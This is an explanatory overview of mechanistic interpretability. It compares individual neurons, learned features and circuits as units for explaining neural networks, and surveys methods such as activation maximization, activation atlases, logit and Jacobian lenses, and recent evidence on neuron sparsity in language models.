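# Neurons, features or circuits as the basic units for explaining neural networks

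## What an explanation of a neural network is built from

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. The engineers who build a language model can therefore read every number in it and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by dividing a network into parts and working out what each part does.

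An explanation of a neural network needs a unit, the smallest part that the explanation gives its own role. The obvious choice is the neuron, a single number inside the network. Early researchers started there and found many neurons that matched recognizable concepts, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Other neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things. By 2023 Anthropic had concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field moved to combinations of neurons picked out by a second, separately trained model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups presented evidence that neurons are easier to understand than that conclusion suggested.

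### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and the whole list is an activation vector. A list of several thousand numbers fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and lengths and angles work the same way in both.

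Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector instead of replacing it:

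new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream, a concept Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

The MLP block turns its input vector into a list of hidden values, applies a nonlinearity (a function whose graph is not a straight line), and turns the result back into a vector the same size as the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "neuron" only for a value taken just after the nonlinearity. By that definition, the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, although some papers call them that.

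### The gated neuron and its two poles

In older networks a neuron computed one weighted sum of its inputs and replaced any negative result with zero, a rule known as ReLU. Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated neuron instead, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe step by step in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Neuron number i takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, after a normalization step that rescales it. One sum is the gate, g_i, and the other is the linear input, u_i. The activation is

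a_i = σ(g_i) · u_i

In Llama, the function σ is Swish, also known as SiLU: σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z for large positive z, close to zero for large negative z, and dips slightly below zero in between. Gemma uses a similar curve.

The neuron then adds a_i times an output vector, w_i, to the residual stream. The output vector stays fixed after training, so only a_i changes from one token to the next. For this reason, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a vector along a fixed direction whose strength and sign depend on the text.

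Some worked values show the possible cases.

| Gate g | Linear input u | σ(g) | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 | adds a large multiple of w |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 | subtracts a large multiple of w |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.2 | almost none |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 | adds a small multiple of w |

When the gate is open, the sign of the linear input determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, and a ReLU neuron has only the positive one. Because the two poles have opposite effects and different kinds of text can activate them, some researchers count each pole as a separate unit, including Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

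In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. The negative sign is not unusual. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both the linear-input weights and the output vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of its activation is arbitrary.

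### One neuron or a mixture

A quantity that the network keeps track of may lie along a single neuron or along a mixture of several. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 4) on some input. If the network stores the quantity in the first neuron, its value is 3 and the second neuron is irrelevant. If the network stores it in a mixture with weights (0.6, 0.8), its value is

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

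Neither neuron shows this value alone. The activations (0, 6.25) also give 5, although the first neuron is now silent.

A set of weights like (0.6, 0.8) is a direction. For the activations (3, 4), the weighted sum is 5 with these weights and 0 with those of a second direction at right angles, (−0.8, 0.6). The pair (5, 0) therefore describes the same state as (3, 4), with no information lost. A set of directions used for such a description is a basis. The neuron basis has one direction per neuron, in this example (1, 0) and (0, 1).

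Psychologists and neuroscientists argued earlier over the same distinction, between local and distributed codes. In a local code, one unit stands for one thing, while in a distributed code, a thing corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) gives the example of a text file, where a computer stores each letter as a joint pattern of eight bits. Distributed codes are much harder to decipher because any subset of units might carry information, and even twenty neurons have about a million subsets.

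Paul Smolensky pointed out in 1986 that a network's concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. His work belonged to the school of parallel distributed processing, which generally assumed distributed codes. According to *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018), this assumption was so strong that few researchers checked single units. Gale and his colleagues checked them in small networks that sorted 500-bit patterns into ten classes, and usually found local codes in 0–10% of the hidden units.

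In neuroscience, the best evidence for local codes came from recordings of single cells. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex tuned to particular orientations, and in 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human medial temporal lobe that fired for one person or object, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. Other recordings, from the frontal lobes of macaques, showed many cells responding to several aspects of a task at once, which supports population coding, the view that the joint pattern carries the meaning. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) review this history in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* and regard the dispute as open, with an answer that depends on the brain region and the task. Even the Aniston cell is not clear-cut evidence for a local code. Gale and colleagues note that the experimenters had shown the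 patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 other images would also have made the cell fire.

### Why the neuron basis is privileged

Although (3, 4) and (5, 0) describe the same state equally well, the architecture gives a reason to prefer the neuron basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. If the values just before a ReLU are (3, −4), ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Along the two mixed directions from the example above, the same state is (−1.4, −4.8), and ReLU would turn both values into zero, so a network that applied its nonlinearity along those directions would compute something else.

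A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. Gated neurons have one too, since the multiplication σ(g_i) · u_i pairs each gate with the linear input of the same neuron. The *Primer* makes the usual inference that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something individually. This is a good reason to look at neurons first, but they may still be uninterpretable.

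The MLP's output has no such basis. Each of its coordinates is a weighted sum over all the neurons, and it joins the residual stream without passing through another nonlinearity. Later layers also read the stream through weighted sums. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let h be the residual stream, W a weight matrix that reads it, and Q a rotation, with Qᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Then

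(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

If someone rotates the residual stream and the weights that read from it to match, every later computation receives the same numbers as before. Only the normalization step in between can prevent this. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes the problem to the separate scaling factor that normalization can apply to each coordinate.

The choice between activations and outputs affects how many units an explanation needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that control whether the model prefers a singular or a plural verb. The sets they found among MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those among MLP outputs, and they suspect the privileged basis is the reason. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used MLP outputs to represent neurons, which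 put neurons at a disadvantage.

Trained models do not follow the theory of the residual stream exactly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated evidence that its coordinates are special and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the weight updates one dimension at a time. De Varda and colleagues tested whether the coordinates are special in 12 language models. They paired each unit of one model with the best-matching axis of another, measured the correlation on sentences held back from the matching, and repeated the procedure after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones, and it was higher with the original axes in every pair of models. The original axes also matched brain scans of people reading sentences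 better than the rotated axes did. The best rotation the team could find did better still, hence the phrase "partially canonical" in the paper's title. The gap of 0.02 is weak support for interpreting these coordinates one by one, but its consistency counts against treating them as wholly arbitrary.

### Features, superposition, ablation and sparsity

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or having a plural subject. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) describes as linear combinations of neurons.

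A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues observe that whether a unit is called polysemantic depends on what a researcher counts as one concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once someone understands the computation they serve. De Varda and colleagues argue that polysemanticity doesn't make a neuron arbitrary, because a unit can respond to several things and still favour some information more than a random mixture of units would.

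Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. With two neurons, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A third must overlap with at least one of them, so reading the third feature also picks up some of the signal from the others. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) rightly distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, since superposition may explain only some polysemantic neurons.

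Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and then seeing what changes in the model's output. Setting it to zero is simpler but can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

An activation vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero or close to it, and an explanation is sparse if it needs only a few units. Ablation connects the two. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged.

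### The four candidates

Researchers have proposed four kinds of unit:

- Individual neurons, or their poles, are already present in the network, so nobody has to train a second model to find them.
- Directions within one layer are mixtures of neurons or of residual-stream coordinates, which researchers usually find by fitting a dictionary, a set of directions chosen so that a few of them add up to any given activation vector.
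- Features that span several layers read the residual stream at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, so that one unit can stand for something the network carries through many steps.
- Circuits and weight components place the unit in the network's connections: a circuit is a group of connected units that accounts for one behaviour, and a weight component is a piece of the weights themselves, such as the parts into which Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split single neurons in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*.

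Neurons, features and circuits overlap as candidates for the basic unit. A neuron is a direction with one nonzero weight, and a circuit is made of connected units. Arora and colleagues' definition of circuits allows those units to be either neurons or learned features, so two researchers can agree that circuits are the goal and still disagree about what to build them from.

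## How researchers see what a unit responds to

To compare neurons with directions or circuits, researchers first need to know what each unit does. Most methods involve finding inputs that activate the unit, either by searching existing data or by generating artificial ones. Others measure how the unit's output affects the model's predictions. The choice of method matters because the same unit can look meaningless with one method and clear with another.

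### The strongest inputs in a dataset

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every input and select the inputs with the highest values. These are photographs for an image model and passages of text for a language model, usually with the activation marked on each token. A person then looks for something the top examples share.

Looking at the examples that activate a unit most strongly works if the unit responds to one kind of thing, the dataset contains that thing, and the strongest responses are typical of the rest. Even then, the examples may not show whether the unit is responding to that thing or to something that usually appears with it. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to planes in general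 or only to planes in the sky.

The choice of dataset can completely change what a unit appears to respond to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on four collections of text. The sentences from the question site Quora that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. The units in this study were coordinates of the final layer's output rather than MLP neurons, so the result may not fully carry over to the latter.

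Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a single unit, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and only 14% of the sets drawn at random. A shared theme among a unit's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

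Each unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections, but some signals were stable. Within a single collection, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation for 23–30% of word–unit pairs. The same was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

### Activation maximization

Instead of searching for an input, a researcher can construct one. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, activation maximization, for image networks in 2009. The best-known version comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. If a(I) is the unit's activation on an image I, the aim is to find

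I* = argmax [a(I) − λR(I)]

where R(I) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. The procedure is gradient ascent:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the quantity to be maximized.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases this quantity.
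5. Repeat, typically for a few thousand steps.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

Without the penalty or some other constraint, the result is mostly noise, because networks respond strongly to fine, meaningless patterns that never occur in photographs. This weakness is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that mislead a network but mean nothing to a person. The architecture is part of the cause. Many image networks skip positions or pool neighbouring values as they shrink the image from layer to layer, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

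One remedy is a regularizer, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise but also blurs real edges. Another is to transform the image at random before each step, so that the optimization strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after small changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again by up to eight pixels.

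A third remedy is to have the program adjust the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such patterns, from broad patches of light and dark to fine grain. This method, called a Fourier parameterization, also rescales the waves so that fine grain no longer grows fastest. This doesn't change which images are the best solutions, but it makes gradient ascent more likely to reach a smooth one. When Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used pixels instead in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, their pictures resembled noise.

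Strengthening these constraints reduces noise in the pictures but makes it harder to tell whether a detail comes from the network being studied or from the constraint. This problem is worst when the constraint comes from a second network trained to generate realistic images. This method produces the most lifelike pictures, but some of what they show may have nothing to do with the unit.

Activation maximization also produces one picture at a time, but a neuron may respond to several things, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. To address this, Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For one neuron, a single image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested fur texture instead, and photographs from the dataset broadly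 confirmed this. The method can also make a neuron look less coherent, as when it produced cats, foxes and cars for the well-known cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1.

### From single neurons to whole activation vectors

The same procedure works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the image. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, each neuron is repeated at every position in the image, and the copies together form a channel. Most published pictures of "neurons" in these networks show channels.

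| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| One neuron at one position | its activation |
| A channel | the average activation of its copies |
| A direction v | the dot product h · v, where h is the layer's activation vector |
| A whole activation vector a | the cosine similarity (h · a) / (‖h‖ ‖a‖) |

The last two rows differ in whether the size of the activations counts. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activations (3, 4) match exactly and give a dot product of 5. The activations (0, 10) match less well, because the first neuron is inactive, but they give a dot product of 8. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 for (3, 4) and 0.8 for (0, 10). It suits a researcher who wants to reproduce a particular mixture of neurons, but it doesn't measure how strong the mixture was. Dey and colleagues averaged cosine similarity over all positions in the image.

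A single picture shows only one end of a direction. To see how the response changes along it, Dey and colleagues collected activations from a million photographs and used standard statistical methods to find directions that account for much of the variation. They took evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values along each direction and converted each point back into a full activation vector. Then they drew the vectors in order. The middle one corresponds to the average activation vector, and the two ends usually show opposites. Along one direction in the first layer of InceptionV1, for example, vertical stripes become steadily finer.

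The statistical method affected what they found. In a test on artificial filters that varied in stripe width, angle and phase, independent component analysis recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires directions at right angles to each other, missed the angle, and two other methods recovered none of them. Interpreting each direction took about two minutes, and the team warned that people tend to see the change they expect.

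### Neuron groups and activation atlases

Pictures of single neurons do not show which neurons work together. In 2018 a second Distill article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, grouped neurons using non-negative matrix factorization. The activations for one image form a table with a row for each position and a column for each neuron. The method approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One defines a few groups of neurons, and the other gives the strength of each group at each position. A researcher can then look at a handful of pictures instead of hundreds, but the groups apply only to that image.

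In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of a whole layer. They compared neurons to letters, which are less informative about a language than words are. To build an atlas, they ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector from one random position in each. They arranged the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together. Then they divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and drew the averages. For the drawings, they multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, as a compromise between the two measures.

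The atlases led to testable predictions. One picture that contributed to "great white shark" looked like the stitching on a baseball, and adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the network label it a great white shark. Ten patches of this kind, tested on 1,000 photographs each, produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. This is evidence that an atlas can reveal real mechanisms, but it doesn't establish how often, because the team picked promising cases by hand.

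An atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sample, averages away differences within a cell, and changes with the size of the grid and the layout method. It also doesn't show how a combination breaks down into neurons, which limits its use in choosing between units.

### Whether the pictures inform people

Attractive pictures can give a false sense of understanding, so researchers began to test whether the pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one strongly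 activating reference image, the scores fell to 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

Synthetic images were therefore informative, but less so than the photographs the researchers had included as a simple baseline. The researchers deliberately made the test easy by taking one of the two new photographs from the top of the activation range and the other from the bottom. Using photographs as the new images may also have favoured photographic references.

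Supporters of synthetic images had also claimed that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part. Participants recruited online had to choose the version that activated the unit more.

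| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Both kinds | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63% accuracy. The synthetic images therefore had no measurable advantage in the one task designed to detect one. However, the squares had a fixed size, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered.

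Sequences along a direction need a different kind of test. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues asked 22 people to tell an ordered sequence from a shuffled copy. In every layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The test measures whether people can see a steady change, not whether they understand its role in the network. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a related comparison between neurons and dictionary elements.

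A picture can also misrepresent the network, however well people read it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave InceptionV1 a small circuit that distinguished photographs from synthetic images. Each output unit responded to photographs as before. During activation maximization, the circuit substituted a different signal, so the picture could show anything the researchers chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the pictures for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

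Few people would tamper with a network in this way, so the team also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated pictures for its output units, each of which represents a known class, and compared the activations with those from real photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from a synthetic cat resembled those from photographs of cats about as little as those from photographs of unrelated things. The network therefore reached the right output through largely different processing. This result is the more damaging of the two, though it concerns output units and may not apply equally to neurons in early layers.

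Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations does not guarantee a better prediction of its activation on other inputs than guessing the midpoint between those two values. For example, consider two units whose responses to an input x between 0 and 1 are x and x⁵⁰. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so activation maximization gives the same picture for both. At x = 0.9, however, the first has an activation of 0.9 and the second about 0.005.

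### Descriptions and output readouts for language models

Text is harder to optimize than images because a token cannot change by a small amount. Researchers who study language models therefore rely mainly on the passages that activate a unit most strongly, and often have another language model describe them. This model receives the passages with the unit's activations marked and writes a short summary. A model given only the summary then predicts the unit's activations on other passages, and the correlation between the predicted and true activations is the summary's score. OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. The procedure lets researchers survey large numbers of units, but a description based on a narrow set of passages will only cover what the unit responds to in those passages.

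Language models also allow a readout from the other side. The model ends by comparing the residual stream with a vector r_k for each token k. If we ignore the layers in between and the final normalization, a neuron with activation a_i and output vector w_i changes the token's score by

a_i × (r_k · w_i)

Sorting the tokens by r_k · w_i ranks them by how strongly the neuron promotes them, and a negative activation reverses the ranking. The same shortcut applied to the whole residual stream is called the logit lens. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, and it often gives unreadable results in early layers.

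The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an attempt to correct this. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream alters the final layer, both at the current token and at all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

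To find the words that a residual-stream vector tends to make the model produce, now or later, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and compare the result with the token vectors. Because J_ℓ is averaged over prompts, it leaves out effects that depend on one particular prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

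The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* tested it on 60 prompts and found that it was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. This is a reason for caution with small models, but recovering the next token is not the J-lens's main purpose. The method was also designed for whole residual-stream vectors. A neuron's output vector has the same number of dimensions, so researchers can put it through the same matrix, but the published results do not establish that the readout would be reliable for single neurons.

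A neuron's inputs can suggest a different role from its outputs because the neuron uses separate weights to read from the residual stream and to write to it. Training favours a neuron whose output is useful, even if the situations where it is useful have little in common. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" would seem polysemantic from its inputs alone, but it promotes the same word each time.

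Conversely, a neuron that responds to a clear set of inputs may promote a meaningless list of tokens, because its output mainly affects later neurons rather than the final prediction. Attribution graphs, which trace influence from unit to unit, can follow such indirect effects. In preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections also predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

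### What the strongest activations leave out

Most of these input-side methods focus on a tiny part of a unit's activation range. Network Dissection, a widely used method that matches neurons in image models to labelled objects, uses only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues studied the last layer of ResNet18, an image network. They divided each neuron's full activation range into five bands and looked for the best description of each band.

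The lowest activation band had no specific meaning in 93% of cases. Its descriptions were the same broad mixtures of colours and common objects that the method produced for untrained networks. Higher bands were more specific and sometimes formed a sensible progression. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, while another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths.

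When the team judged 128 neurons across all five activation bands, about 85% responded to unrelated things. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had put the share at 31%. The judgments were subjective, and five descriptions, one for each band, give more chances for a mismatch than one. Weak activations may also have little effect on the output. Even so, a neuron that responds to one kind of thing at its highest activations may respond to others at lower ones, so a count of interpretable neurons is hard to interpret without knowing which activations were examined.

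For gated neurons, researchers also have to look for the inputs that produce the most positive and the most negative activations. A list of the "John" neuron's highest activations would miss the passages where it promotes "John", because its activations there are negative.

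## The case for individual neurons

Researchers who favour neurons start from the fact that the network itself computes with them. In a model such as Llama, the output of an MLP block is the sum of what its neurons add:

MLP output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

This equation is exact. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, contrast working with neurons with studying a model through "a learned proxy". A dictionary of learned features is such a proxy. It has to be trained, it reproduces the activations only approximately, and the explanation leaves out anything it misses. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, adds that a researcher who trusts neurons can start experimenting on the network at once, while one who doesn't must first extract a set of features, and usually ends up studying those instead of the network.

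However, the equation is exact only if it includes every neuron. An explanation that names ten neurons, or summarizes each one in a sentence, loses information too. The equation also leaves out the attention blocks, which have no neurons in this sense. The case for neurons therefore needs evidence that only a few neurons matter at a time and that short descriptions of them are accurate.

### The rotation test

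The best early evidence that neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions came from image networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) considers two explanations for why single neurons often match recognizable things. One is that almost any direction does, so a random mixture of neurons would be just as meaningful as one neuron. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that they saw no difference between single neurons and random mixtures. The other is that training produces a special basis, in which individual neurons align with things that matter for the task.

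To decide between these explanations, the team needed a way to count meaningful units without relying on anyone's impressions. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly down to the pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions that carried each label:

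IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio, the "intersection over union", exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each that share only 10 pixels score 10/190, or 0.053. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had at least one detector.

The team scored the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which they had trained to recognize places. Then they rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones, and scored the layer again. The number of concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Rotation also lowered the score in versions of AlexNet trained on two other datasets.

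The rotation didn't remove any information, because later layers can reverse it exactly. A network whose upper layers were retrained on rotated activations reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well even if one has far more readable units than the other.

This is strong evidence that AlexNet's neurons are better units than random mixtures, but it doesn't show that they are the best units, since a carefully chosen mixture could do better. The test also counted only each unit's best-matching label, so a neuron that responded to both cats and cars could still count as a success. The result also depends on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalization, a common technique that standardizes activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts the neurons matched.

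The result is compatible with Bolukbasi and colleagues' later finding that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as single units, because the units they studied were not neurons.

### Why most researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons in language models seemed much harder to interpret. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how an easily interpretable neuron for "blue" would behave. It would activate strongly wherever the word occurs and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would push the output towards or away from blue things. Few neurons in language models appeared to meet this standard.

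Two results from 2023 were especially discouraging. OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 automatically, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. At Anthropic, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Superposition appeared to explain these failures. If unrelated features share a neuron, a better description of the neuron won't help, because there is no single thing to describe. Researchers would first have to separate the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents this account as standard in November 2026. Cammarata rejects it, based mainly on experiments with image networks.

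The 2023 figures depend on the tools as well as the networks. OpenAI's score was low whenever GPT-4 wrote a poor description, whether or not a better one existed. Anthropic's model had only one layer, so its neurons had no earlier MLP neurons to build on. Both results were reasonable grounds for trying something else, but neither established that neurons in larger models would be impossible to interpret with better tools.

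### How few neurons a model needs at a time

Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could be poor units of explanation. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might respond strongly to such a wide range of inputs that no short description covers them, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they will be active. The team tested all three possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba.

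This model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The team kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero. In their follow-up study, inneratom-ai report that this left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, or 7.8%. Removing the others raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

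Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss starts at 2.0, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. The damage is modest on average, and the neurons that are kept differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the model's neurons are useless.

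Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile at the positive end and below the 3rd at the negative end. This suggests that researchers interpreting neurons can concentrate on these extremes, where neurons are easiest to describe.

The 7.8% figure somewhat understates the share of neurons the model kept, because it excludes a shared expert that the model uses on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When they ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%, which is still sparse. Across 23 models, they found that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

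Mixtures of experts may also be unusually favourable to the case for neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* presents evidence that sparsity pushes both neurons and whole experts towards a single meaning, and proposes the expert as the better unit. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting them with a standard clustering method had nearly the same effect. They had not yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata, however, reports roughly similar results for neurons in mixtures of experts and in ordinary models.

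### Modes and descriptions

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later ones used it. They repeated this in many contexts and grouped the resulting small circuits by similarity. Each group is a "mode", a distinct way in which the model uses the neuron.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that affected the model far more than the others. The rest had only a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, so they make the weaker claim that a neuron has a small number of functions, rather than that each neuron means one thing.

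Modes change how researchers judge a neuron. Under the older standard, a neuron failed if the passages that activated it had no common subject. Under the new one, passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the same parts of the network activate the neuron and use its output in the same way. This standard has the advantage of relying on connections, which are facts about the network. But researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same mode, and a looser criterion gives fewer modes.

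The team then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions by giving them to another model, the judge, in three ways:

- The judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token. The team removed the neuron, put the estimates in its place and measured how far the model recovered. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
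- The judge wrote new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

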